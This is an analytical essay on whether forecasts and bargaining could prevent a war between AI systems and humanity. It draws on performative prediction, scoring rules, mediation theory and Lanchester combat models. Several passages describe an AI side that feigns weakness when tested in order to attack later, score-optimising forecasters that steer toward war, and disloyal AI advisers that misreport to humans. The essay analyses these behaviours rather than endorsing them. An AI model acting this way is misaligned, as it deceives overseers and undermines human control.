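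Even where a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole function R, including how far people will believe the announcement. If the human side only half believes the forecast in the 0.8 − 0.5x example and reacts half as strongly, the true chance becomes 0.8 − 0.25x and the correct announcement rises from 0.53 to 0.64. To announce an accurate forecast, a forecaster would have to know how much each side trusts it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, finds that in a model of a whole economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

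*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a 2025 machine-learning paper, shows that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence them. This doesn't contradict the example with no correct forecast, because the paper defines accuracy statistically. Roughly, forecasts are accurate if a set of tests can't distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn according to the forecasts.

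For example, over many disputes in which the human side arms if the forecast chance of an AI win reaches 0.5, a forecaster could announce 0.50 half the time and 0.49 the other half. The AI side's true chance would be 0.3 after a forecast of 0.50 and 0.7 after a forecast of 0.49. It would therefore win about half of any wars that followed, and the forecaster's record would look good to anyone who grouped the two forecasts together. But each forecast would be wrong by about 20 points, so the record would be little help to two sides deciding whether to fight a particular war.

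### Finding a correct forecast by trial and error

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its current name in machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. It is performatively stable if it is calibrated against the outcomes that follow when people act on it, rather than against past outcomes. Developers usually retrain their models when the data changes, and the paper identifies the conditions under which repeated retraining settles at a stable point.

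In one of the two examples with a fixed point, the true chance is 0.8 − 0.5x. A forecaster who starts at 0.8 and keeps correcting itself announces 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55. Each error is half the size of the one before, so the forecasts close in on 0.53. In the other example, the human side's trigger lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the forecaster's estimate responds much more sharply. Starting at 0.55, the forecaster announces 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7 again, and never reaches the correct forecast of 0.5.

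In earlier work, retraining reached a fixed point if the model had only a small influence on the data. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) tries to explain why retraining might also reach one when the influence is strong. He assumes that the model doesn't affect at least a small component of what it predicts, such as an item's intrinsic quality. Other extensions of the theory are relevant to a dispute between two sides. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), several learners who retrain at the same time can reach stable points under suitable conditions, and one model accounts for the trust a forecaster loses when its predictions are inaccurate.

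All of this work relies on a forecaster seeing what happens and trying again. A forecaster of the first AI–human war could not do that, so it would have to calculate the fixed point from a model of how both sides react. Practising on smaller disputes would help only if both sides reacted to those forecasts as they would to a forecast of war.

### Forecasters that want a good score

A forecast of who would win a war tends to make that outcome less likely, because it gives the expected loser a reason to prepare. A forecast that war will break out can cause the war it predicts, because if striking first brings an advantage, a side that expects an attack has a reason to attack. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Hermits produce patterns like those in traffic jams, and trackers produce bank runs. In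 his model, a group made up entirely of trackers can make a public forecast come true by believing it.

When this happens, several different forecasts can all be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI announces a chance x, the true chance becomes

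x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9).

Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. If the same formula described the chance of war between two nervous opponents, a forecaster could announce either 10% or 90% and be right. Accuracy alone would give no reason to prefer the 10% forecast. Trial and error might not lead to it either, since a forecaster who started just above 60% would drift up towards 90%.

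Scoring rules usually determine forecasters' reputations, and they may also be used to train AI forecasters. A common one is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better. It is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its honest belief. But this guarantee assumes that nobody involved "can influence the predicted event", an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

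Without that assumption, a forecaster can improve its score by making events easier to predict. An honest forecast of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while an honest forecast of 10% or 90% has one of 0.09. In the bank-run formula, the forecaster can improve its score further by exaggerating. If it announces that a run is certain, the true chance rises to 94.6% and its expected score is 0.054. The best low forecast is about 3%, which leaves the true chance at about 8% and gives an expected score of 0.078. A forecaster designed only to optimize its score would therefore announce that the run was certain.

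If the formula described war, this forecaster would bring one about, even if it were not hostile and had no stake in the dispute (a stake would give it other motives to lie). This result depends on the formula, and if peace were easier to make certain, the same forecaster would steer towards peace. The danger is that it would favour whichever of war and peace was more predictable.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had also shown that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect beliefs, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it is a forecast of certainty. The size of the distortion depends on how much influence the forecaster has. In the 0.8 − 0.5x example, a forecaster minimising its Brier score would announce 0.525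 when the true chance would be 0.5375, an error that would hardly matter. But errors of more than 5 to 10% were common in Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations.

Better scoring rules can solve part of the problem. Chan constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in his model, which includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecaster's influence is bounded, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes. They also prove that no rule can do this for questions with more than two outcomes, and a question about war could easily have more, such as victory for either side, stalemate or a settlement. Oesterheld and colleagues find that some other arrangements, such as prediction markets and repeated retraining, lead to forecasts at or near fixed points. These arrangements would make the forecaster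 honest, but the forecast in the bank-run example could still end up at 90%.

### When only one side can predict the other

Holmes and Moriarty are equally good at reasoning about each other, but an AI side might predict humans much better than humans could predict it. Its forecasting skill would then help it fight, so improving the forecast would change p.

Suppose the AI side can attack one of two sites and the human side can defend only one. The AI side wins if it attacks the undefended site. If neither side can predict the other, the AI side wins half the time. If the AI side can predict which site the human side will defend 80% of the time, it wins 80% of the time.

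This advantage could cause a war whether or not the human side knows about it. If the human side doesn't know, it still puts p at 0.5 while the AI side knows that p is 0.8, and a gap of 30 points rules out a deal when war would destroy a fifth of the disputed value. The AI side could try to prove its skill by showing the human side its predictions, but the human side would then change its plans and the predictions would no longer hold. If the human side foresees the AI side's skill, it expects the AI side's chance of winning to rise by 30 points. In Powell's version of the model with endless rounds, a lasting rise of that size gives a patient human side a reason to attack first. If one side controlled the result, a project to build extremely accurate forecasters could therefore create the shift in power that leads to war, even if the project was meant to prevent one.

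On the other hand, a side that can predict its opponent can avoid some wars. An AI side that read the human side's resolve correctly would demand the most the human side was willing to concede, instead of gambling on a larger demand, and there would be no war. But the human side would get no more from this peace than it could have expected from fighting.

*Collective motion of predictive swarms* provides some evidence that the advantage of forecasting depends on being one-sided. In its simulation of simple agents competing for a resource, a few agents that predicted the future did better than the many that didn't. When most of the competitors also predicted, the more predictive agents got less of the resource, and the group became less likely to settle into a stable pattern. The model is inspired by biology and includes nothing like armies or bargaining, so it supports the general point only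 weakly.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger thinks even a perfect intelligence would gain less from prediction than this suggests. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that opponents in war quickly learn to avoid predictability by adopting mixed strategies. In the example with two sites, the human side could toss a coin to decide which one to defend. If it kept the result secret until the attack, the AI side would win half the time however well it understood human psychology. The human side could also announce that it was using a coin, just as Holmes could announce his percentages, and both sides could then agree that p was 0.5.

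Weisiger's main historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the French and British about where the main attack would come. But if the French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and moved forces towards the Ardennes, they might have cut off and encircled the attacking army. He argues that an advanced AI might have identified the best plan available, but that the plan would still have been a gamble. He adds that a military AI might have blind spots that its opponents could exploit, especially when new.

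Randomising protects a side from an opponent who can predict its choices, but it doesn't remove the opponent's other advantages. If the human side had five sites and could defend only one, the AI side would hit an undefended site 80% of the time even if the defended site were chosen at random. Randomising also requires commanders to carry out the randomly chosen plan even when they dislike it, and to hide their preparations. Weisiger expects opponents to learn this quickly, but they might not have time in a first war against a much faster opponent.

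A coin also doesn't help against an attack the human side doesn't know is possible. Weisiger accepts that an advanced AI might significantly outperform humans in cyber conflict, because it could be much better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. He thinks existing precautions would limit the damage, and points out that an AI has no reliable way to reach systems physically cut off from networks. But in a war over information and the internet, which Goldstein thinks is possible, cutting systems off would mean giving up part of what the two sides were fighting over.

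## Theory: can a forecast from an interested party be believed?

The AI side will usually know more about its own strength than anyone else, so the simplest way for the human side to estimate p would be to ask it. In the earlier example with a single offer, where a war would destroy a fifth of the disputed value, the human side would offer 0.24 to an AI side it knew to be weak (p = 0.3) and 0.48 to one it knew to be strong (p = 0.6). If the human side believed whatever it was told, a weak AI side would claim to be strong and double its share. Both types would therefore make the same claim, so the human side would learn nothing from it and should make the offer it would have made without asking.

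### Bluffing and feigned weakness

Economists call a message like this cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) traces the study of cheap talk to a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, and explains that such talk generally works only when the speaker and the listener have enough interests in common. Two people who are trying to meet have no reason to lie about where they will be. But opponents in a dispute have the incentive to bluff that Fearon described, and so does the human side when it announces its own resolve.

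An AI side that planned to attack would have the opposite motive, to look weak. Suppose a human side that thought its opponent was weak would leave its networks poorly guarded, which would raise a strong AI side's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8. War would then be worth 0.64 to the AI side, more than the 0.48 it could get by proving its strength, so it would claim to be weak and attack. Branislav Slantchev has analysed this dilemma in a separate model, in which a strong side wants to look strong while it bargains but weak if it ends up fighting. AI systems that behave differently when tested could feign weakness in the same way.

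A low announcement is therefore no more trustworthy than a high one. The human side couldn't solve the problem by assuming the opposite of whatever the AI side claimed, because the AI side would then change its claims.

### Evidence that the other side can check

The AI side could offer proof instead, such as test results or a demonstration. A well-known argument holds that if proof is possible, everyone will eventually provide it. Suppose the two sides will divide the value in proportion to their estimated chances of winning, and the AI side's chance is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The AI side can prove which it is. If it shows nothing, the human side's best estimate is the average, 0.5.

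An AI side with a chance of 0.8 would do better to show its evidence, so that the human side estimates its chance at 0.8. The human side can foresee this, so it will assume that a silent AI side has a chance of at most 0.6 and lower its estimate for a silent side to 0.4. An AI side with a chance of 0.6 now gains by showing its evidence too. That lowers the estimate for a silent side to 0.3, so an AI side with a chance of 0.4 also shows its evidence. Only the weakest type has nothing to gain from proof, so the human side can infer that a silent AI side is the weakest type.

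*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) credits this result, known as unravelling, to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Unravelling would greatly help the optimists' case, because the human side would learn the AI side's strength without having to trust it. However, the paper also lists several conditions under which unravelling fails.

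War can still occur if proving one's chance of winning uses up resources. Suppose that in the example proof uses up 0.1 of the disputed value. An AI side with a 0.4 chance of winning would then end up with 0.3 whether it proved its chance or stayed silent. War is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to it, so it fights. The two stronger types still prove their chances and settle.

Unravelling can also fail when the human side doesn't know whether the AI side can prove anything. If some strong AI sides have no convincing evidence, silence is no longer a sure sign of weakness, so weak ones can stay silent too. This problem would probably be common with a new kind of weapon. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, a government would have struggled to convince an enemy from calculations alone that its bomb would work.

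The hardest case is one where proving an advantage destroys it. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with a country that has a weak point in one of two places. Its enemy would gain from attacking the right place but lose more from attacking the wrong one, so it won't attack while it has to guess. Inspectors who came to assess the country's army would also find the weak point. A strong country may therefore refuse to let them in, even if refusing leads to war. In the example with a single offer, the AI side expects 0.48 from war and would also get 0.48 if it proved its strength, so even a small loss from exposure would make it prefer war.

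Cyber weapons have the same problem, since an AI side that demonstrated a flaw in the human side's software would show it what to fix. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the commercial version, which the economist Kenneth Arrow identified. A buyer wants to examine information before paying for it, but after examining it no longer needs to buy it.

The AI side may not benefit from proving its strength, even if doing so uses no resources and does it no harm. The unravelling argument depends on the AI side's share rising with its proven strength. But a human side that can make an ultimatum will respond to proof by offering exactly what war is worth to the AI side. A strong AI side then does no better than it would by fighting, and a weak one loses any chance of an offer worth more to it than war. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations like this, in which the informed party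 does not benefit from full disclosure. It finds that giving that party evidence it can disclose has effects that are hard to predict, and that in some equilibria the party does worse than if it could disclose nothing.

### Uncertainty that the sides create on purpose

The AI side can create new secrets as well as keep the ones it starts with. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) analyses models in which two states begin with no private information, choose how much to invest in their armed forces and then bargain. In these models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

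For example, suppose the AI side can secretly spend 0.1 of the disputed value to raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6. If the human side expected the AI side to arm, it would offer 0.48, and the AI side would do better to take the offer without arming. If the human side expected the AI side not to arm, it would offer 0.24, and the AI side would do better to arm and fight, which is worth 0.48 − 0.1 = 0.38. Neither choice is best for the AI side once the human side expects it, so the AI side has to be unpredictable.

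In equilibrium, the AI side arms about 55% of the time and the human side makes the generous offer about 58% of the time. War breaks out when the AI side has armed and the human side makes the low offer, which happens about 23% of the time.

An inspector who could see whether the AI side had armed would prevent this war. The AI side would always arm, because the human side would then offer it 0.48, leaving it 0.38 after the cost of arming, compared with 0.24 if it didn't arm. But both sides would average the same returns without the inspector, 0.38 for the AI side and 0.52 for the human side, because the money that peace saves is spent on extra weapons. So in this example neither side has any reason to pay for inspection. If the inspection were imperfect, the AI side would also be tempted to cheat, since by secretly not arming it would save the 0.1 cost and still get the offer of 0.48.

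### Mediators and neutral forecasters

Kydd argues that two sides who can't believe each other won't necessarily believe a third party just because it is neutral. He considers a mediator who has some information about each side's resolve and wants only to prevent war. This mediator would tell each side that its opponent was determined to fight, whether or not this was true, because a frightened side makes concessions. Both sides can work this out, so neither believes the warning. In Kydd's model, each side believes such a warning only from a mediator biased in its favor, because that mediator would have told it if its opponent was likely to back down.

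Kydd illustrates this with two attempts at mediation. In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri replied, "The British won't fight." Haig sympathized with Britain, so he would have had reason to give the warning even if it had been false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia, and Russian officials told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia sympathized with Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Two cases can't establish the theory, and Kydd notes that another scholar disputes both Russia's loyalty to Milosevic and the importance of the invasion threat.

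His argument implies that if developers designed an AI forecaster to prevent wars, both sides would have good reason to ignore its warnings. A forecaster designed only to be accurate would be easier to believe, if both sides could confirm that it was designed that way.

Kydd's mediator already has information, but one who has to ask the two sides for it faces the original problem, because a side that would bluff to its opponent would also bluff to the mediator. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) show in *Mediation and Peace* that such a mediator can still reduce the risk of war, even with no power to enforce anything. The mediator hears each side in confidence, sometimes conceals a side's weakness from its opponent, and sometimes ends the mediation.

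For example, suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong side always beats a weak one, equal sides have even chances, and war destroys 30% of the value. A strong side that knows nothing about its opponent expects 0.525 from war, so it won't accept an even split. Under the best arrangement, the mediator proposes the following:

| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
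|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an even split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70/30 in 62.5% of cases and an even split in the rest |
| Both strong | Proposes an even split half the time and otherwise quits, which leads to war |

A strong side that is offered the even split can't tell whether its opponent is weak. The chance is three in seven, which makes war worth exactly 0.5 to the strong side, the same as the split, so it has no reason to refuse. A weak side has no reason to pose as strong, because if its opponent is strong, the mediator might quit and the weak side would lose everything. War happens 12.5% of the time. If the mediator never concealed weakness, it would have to quit 80% of the time when both sides claimed to be strong in order to discourage lying, and the risk of war would rise to 20%.

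This works only if the mediator actually quits. Kydd objects that a mediator who wants peace would not deliberately let a war happen after learning enough to prevent it. A computer program could be more reliable about quitting, because both sides could read its rules in advance. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested such a program in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020). Their subjects bargained over a resource, knowing their own strength but not their opponent's. Some sent messages directly to each other, while others reported to a computer that applied the best rules from the theory.

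Subjects were more honest with the computer, and in particular more willing to admit weakness, but peace was no more frequent. Part of the reason is that the best arrangement is fragile. In the example above, a strong side is exactly indifferent between the even split and war, so if even a few weak sides claim to be strong, war becomes the better choice. Casella and colleagues also found that two thirds of the weaker subjects lost no more than 5% through their mistakes, compared with their best choice, but these small departures from the theory added up to much more conflict.

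Whether confidential mediation helps also depends on what the sides are hiding. Hörner and colleagues contrast their result with work by Fey and Ramsay, who found that such mediation had no advantage over direct talks when the sides' private information was about the cost of war rather than the chance of victory.

A forecaster that could observe both sides' strength directly would do better than any of these mediators. In the example, it could announce what it saw, and both sides would accept 70/30 or an even split, with no risk of war. This is the strongest reason to want a forecaster with its own sources of information. Both sides would still have to believe it, and its announcements could create a new problem.

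### Forecasts that give away secrets

Suppose the human side thinks the AI side has only a 10% chance of winning. Both sides reveal their plans to a trusted forecaster, who reports that the chance is 50%. The human side will infer that the AI side has a secret weapon, and will search its own systems for the weakness the weapon exploits. If it finds and fixes the weakness, the AI side's chance falls back to 10%, and the AI side has lost its advantage without gaining anything in return. An AI side that foresaw this wouldn't reveal its plans to the forecaster.

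Commenters in an online discussion of this problem proposed that the two sides sign a treaty before they learn the result of a simulated war. The treaty would set out what each side owes the other for every possible outcome. The human side would still learn about the hidden weapon, but the treaty would already commit it to giving the AI side a larger share. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives a related example, based on Powell, of a territory that two countries can't divide. If both trust a simulator in which one country wins 60% of runs, they can run it once more and give the territory to the winner. Each country has the same chance of getting the territory as it would in a real war, and neither suffers the losses of fighting.

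The human side might not sign such a treaty. If it is confident of winning, it could instead propose fixed terms based on its own estimate. An AI side with no hidden weapon would lose nothing by accepting, so an AI side that insisted on the simulation would reveal that it had one. The commenters answered that the forecaster should refuse to help unless both sides agree to a treaty that covers every outcome. The alternative would then be a real war, which is worse for both sides as long as the simulation is accurate.

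One commenter built a game to test whether both sides would always choose arbitration. In the terms used here, a war transfers 20 units from the loser to the winner, and it destroys another 2 of the winner's units and 10 of the loser's. The AI side has a hidden exploit half the time, and the exploit gives it an even chance of winning. Otherwise the human side wins. The human side can also give up 3 units for a search that always finds and removes the exploit. The arbitrator awards the human side 20 units if there is no exploit and nothing if there is one.

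Arbitration is therefore worth 10 units to the human side on average. If the human side searches and then fights, it certainly wins and keeps 15 units (18 minus 3 for the search). The commenter was right that it would rather do this, so universal arbitration is not an equilibrium. But if the search used more than 8 units, the human side would no longer gain by searching and fighting.

The arbitrator in this game also forecasts the wrong war, because it assumes when setting the award that the human side won't search first. Correcting the forecast would not prevent war if the AI side could attack before the search. An AI side with an exploit loses only 6 units on average from a surprise attack, so it will concede no more than 6. The human side can get 15 by searching and fighting, so it will accept no less. No award satisfies both. To keep the peace, someone would have to stop the human side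 from searching and the AI side from attacking until both had carried out the treaty. A better forecast can't solve this commitment problem.

### Advisers whose loyalty is in doubt

Humans may be unable to assess an AI side's abilities by themselves, so the human side may have to rely on AI systems to estimate p. Those systems might share the AI side's goals or training process. A disloyal adviser could exaggerate the AI side's strength to win concessions, or play it down to prepare a surprise.

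Even a small chance of disloyalty affects how much the human side can learn. In the single-offer example, the human side makes the generous offer only if it thinks the AI side is at least 55% likely to be strong. Suppose its initial estimate is 40%. A loyal adviser knows the truth and reports it, while a disloyal one always reports that the AI side is strong. If the adviser has a 25% chance of being disloyal, a report that the AI side is strong raises the human side's estimate to about 73%, and it makes the generous offer. If the chance of disloyalty is 60%, the same report raises the estimate only to about 53%. The human side then makes the low offer, and a strong AI side fights even though the adviser may have told the truth. This resembles Haig's failure with Galtieri.

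Asking more advisers helps only if their loyalties are independent. With three advisers, each with a separate 25% chance of disloyalty, a unanimous report of strength would raise the human side's estimate to about 98%. If all three came from the same training process and would be disloyal together, the second and third reports would add nothing, and the estimate would stay at 73%. The human side would therefore benefit from advisers built by different developers with different data and methods, although it might be hard to show that they didn't share a hidden flaw.

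A record of scored forecasts would help identify skilled forecasters, but it is weaker evidence of loyalty. A disloyal system could forecast elections and prices honestly for years and lie only about the war. If the two sides then settled, nobody could score that forecast because the war would not have been fought.

Test results have a similar weakness when an interested party chooses which ones to publish. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one test but can run others in private and reveal only the results it likes. If the sender could gain by being selective, and the audience is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests it can run, the sender does worse than if it could commit to showing only the original test. Even an honest AI developer would therefore suffer if its audience suspected it of hiding unfavorable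 results.

A perfectly loyal adviser can also harm the side it serves. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which a defender's AI system learns whether the defender is strong or weak and can prove it publicly. When the defender is strong, the system proves it and the attacker stays away. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack. On average, the defender does worse than it would without the system. The defender would be better off if the system could commit in advance to saying nothing, but that promise isn't credible, because whenever the defender is strong, the system has a reason to prove it.

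### Inspection and joint training

AI systems might have ways to establish trust that humans lack. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider agents that can read each other's programs and commit to conditional rules. They build on an idea from Moshe Tennenholtz, in which two players each submit a program to play for them. If each program cooperates only when the other is identical to it, neither player gains by submitting a different program.

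DiGiovanni and Clifton apply the same approach to secrets. Each agent submits a program that reveals its private information only if the other side's program is committed to the agreed deal. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. The country with the weak point could then admit inspectors, because it would show its defences only to an opponent that had bound itself not to attack them. Under these conditions, any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium if it leaves each side at least as well off as punishment would.

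The result depends on strong assumptions. Both sides must start with the same prior beliefs, their disclosures must be verifiable, and their commitments must be unbreakable. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their work as an upper bound on what advanced agents could achieve and say that current systems don't have these abilities. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that early programs of this type were brittle because they required an exact match. It also cites experiments in which language-model agents that could read each other's programs sometimes cooperated and sometimes deceived each other.

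Commitment also creates dangers. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes a program that demands everything if it can prove its opponent would give in, and otherwise insists on at least half. Two agents that bind themselves to incompatible demands will fight even if each knows exactly what the other has done. An agent might also shut off a trusted channel of information so that its opponent can't influence it by committing first. DiGiovanni's model assumes no private information, so it doesn't show how the agents would come to agree about their strength.

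Some optimists go further and argue that AI could be the enforcer international politics has always lacked, one that can safely receive each side's secrets, verify them and punish anyone who breaks a deal. Rival AI systems could inspect each other's weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behavior), keep them in joint custody or train a successor together. The optimists accept that reading the weights doesn't show how a system will behave, that one side could sabotage a joint successor, and that every method of verification must itself be verified. They reply that a deal only has to be better than the alternative. The bargaining model gives this some support, because two sides can settle without agreeing exactly on p. A deal could therefore be possible even if inspection left some doubt.

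They also expect leaders to trust these arrangements because leaders will already rely on AI to run their armies and economies. That is more plausible for two states that each trust their own AI systems than for a conflict between AI and humanity, where humans would have to ask systems like their opponent to confirm what the opponent said. Mutual inspection would also be lopsided, because humans might learn to read an AI system's weights, but a human government has no source code to show in return. The government could appoint a program to negotiate and make commitments for it, but it would first have to be sure that the program would serve its interests.

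## Combat simulations: chaos and hidden variables

Even if the two sides found a forecaster they both trusted and told it everything about their own forces, it would still have to work out who would win. Military analysts do this with combat models, which start from each side's forces and apply rules for how those forces fight.

### Lanchester's square law

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published one of the oldest combat models during the First World War. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) derives it from the simple assumptions that all units on both sides fight at once and that each destroys enemy units at a constant rate.

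Let A and B be the number of units each side has left, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemies. A's side then loses units at the rate bB, and B's side at the rate aA. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating shows that

aA² − bB²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts above zero, A's side can't be the one that runs out of units, so A wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives the square law its name.

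Suppose A starts with 1,000 units and B with 900. The sides are evenly matched when A's units are 0.81 times as effective as B's, because 0.81 × 1,000² equals 900². If A's units are 0.85 times as effective, A wins with about 217 units left. If they are 0.77 times as effective, B wins with about 200 left. Both 0.85 and 0.77 are within 5% of 0.81, so an analyst who knew the relative effectiveness to within 5% might still name the wrong winner.

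The ratio is a hidden variable here, meaning that it affects the result but the forecaster can't see it. If the AI side is A and knows the ratio is 0.85, while the human side believes it is 0.77, both sides in the model are certain they will win. They could then settle only if war would destroy at least half of the disputed value.

Plans can be hidden variables too. MacKay shows that if an army is split into equal parts and the enemy fights them one at a time, the army's fighting strength is divided by the number of parts. In the example, A should win when the ratio is 0.85, but if B can fight A's units in two groups of 500, one after the other, B wins with about 620 units left.

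The forecaster also has to use the right Lanchester law. Lanchester's linear law, which he devised for hand-to-hand fighting but which also describes artillery firing blindly into an area, makes a side's strength proportional to its numbers instead of their square. Under this law, the break-even ratio in the example is 0.9, so at a ratio of 0.85, B wins with 50 units left. Two analysts who agreed on every measurement of both armies could still disagree about who would win. This is one way Goldstein's worry about AIs and humans analysing the same data by different methods could come true.

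Past battles have done little to settle which law is right. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law accounts for 99% of the variation in the data from the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, but two rival laws account for 94% and 90%. The same paper reports that the basic laws fail for the battle of Kursk in 1943, where loss rates changed over time. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) finds that neither the linear nor the square law fits the German offensive of 1944. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on the institute's data, eight of them by independent researchers. None of the tests could establish the square law, and the institute says they couldn't really establish the linear law either.

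MacKay thinks the poor fit is partly to be expected, because the law describes constant slaughter without tactics, and armies in that situation rarely keep good daily records. Good records are more likely to come from a series of small engagements, which the law doesn't describe. Analysts have tried fitting the exponents of a more general formula to the data, but the best-fitting exponents vary enormously from battle to battle. MacKay concludes that this kind of model is "of little use in advance prediction" of a particular battle.

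### How chaos limits forecasts

In the square-law example, better measurement solves the problem. An analyst who can tell 0.85 from 0.77 can predict the winner and needs no more precision. Chaos poses a different problem, because a tiny difference in a chaotic system's starting conditions grows until it changes the outcome.

*Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models* (Vinyard, 2001), a thesis by a US Marine Corps major, illustrates this with a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Vinyard starts one run at 0.7 and another at a number that differs from it only in about the sixteenth decimal place. The two runs look identical for about forty steps, but they separate somewhere between the fortieth and fiftieth, and after that one can't be used to predict the other.

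In this example, the gap roughly doubles at each step, so forecasting one more step requires measuring the starting number twice as precisely. Ten more steps require about a thousand times the precision, and twenty more about a million. In general, if errors grow by a factor k in each period, forecasting m further periods requires measurements k^m times as precise.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives a physical example of chaos. Uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom is as large as the bumpers. An observer who knew the ball's position to within a hundredth of a millimetre could forecast about five bounces. Making that measurement 100,000 times more precise, to the width of an atom, would add only about seven more. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger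 and Johnson, 2023) argues that such limits apply to any intelligence, because quantum physics rules out perfectly precise measurement.

### The RAND study

In computer models of combat, a side sometimes does worse when analysts add to its forces. Modellers call such results non-monotonic. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa, 1991), a study for the American research organisation RAND, traced some of them to chaos.

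In their model, a small, effective Blue army fights a larger Red one. At each time step, Red loses one soldier for every 512 in the Blue army, and Blue loses one for every 2,048 in the Red army. This is the square law in discrete steps, and it isn't chaotic. The trouble comes from the rules by which each army reacts to the state of the battle, which Vinyard tabulates:

| Decision | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
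| Call for reinforcements | If Red has at least 4 times Blue's numbers, or Blue falls below 80% of its starting force | If Red has at most 2.5 times Blue's numbers, or Red falls below 80% of its starting force |
| Withdraw | If Red has at least 10 times Blue's numbers, or Blue falls below 70% of its starting force | If Red has at most 1.5 times Blue's numbers, or Red falls below 70% of its starting force |

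Each side has up to five blocks of 300 reserves, and a block takes 70 steps to arrive. The model contains no randomness, so the same starting numbers always produce the same winner.

When Blue starts with 900 soldiers, Red begins to win once it has about 2,800 and keeps winning as its army grows. But when Blue starts with 450, the winner changes many times as Red's army grows from 700 to 1,800.

The reinforcement rules may explain this. Red calls for reinforcements when it has less than 2.5 times as many soldiers as Blue. Against 450 Blue soldiers, a Red army of 1,120 starts slightly below that ratio, so it calls for them immediately. A Red army of 1,140 starts slightly above it, and the ratio rises at first because Red is winning. By these rules, Red wouldn't call for reinforcements until about step 240, when Blue's own arrive. Starting with 20 more soldiers therefore delays Red's 300 reinforcements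 by about 240 steps.

Dewar and colleagues concluded that non-monotonic results can be widespread when a model includes decisions of this kind, that they are hard to remove, and that they can also occur in larger models. In a passage Vinyard quotes, they advised analysts who use models to compare strategies or weapons to either remove the modelled decisions or verify that the model is monotonic in the region that interests them. A later journal version, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), points out that few modellers claim to predict what will happen in a battle, but many believe their models can show which of two forces is better, and a non-monotonic model can't be relied on even for that.

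The advice creates a problem for anyone who wants to estimate p. Removing the decisions would make the model more stable but less realistic, because commanders in real wars do call for reserves and retreat.

### How far real combat is chaotic

The RAND study set off a long argument among military analysts, which Vinyard reviews. One critic, Cooper, made a small change to the rules, letting armies count their reserves when deciding whether to withdraw, and the non-monotonic results disappeared. Huber and Tolk found that these results largely disappeared if commanders followed rules based on their mission instead of fixed thresholds. On this view, much of the chaos came from simulated commanders who behaved more mechanically than real ones would.

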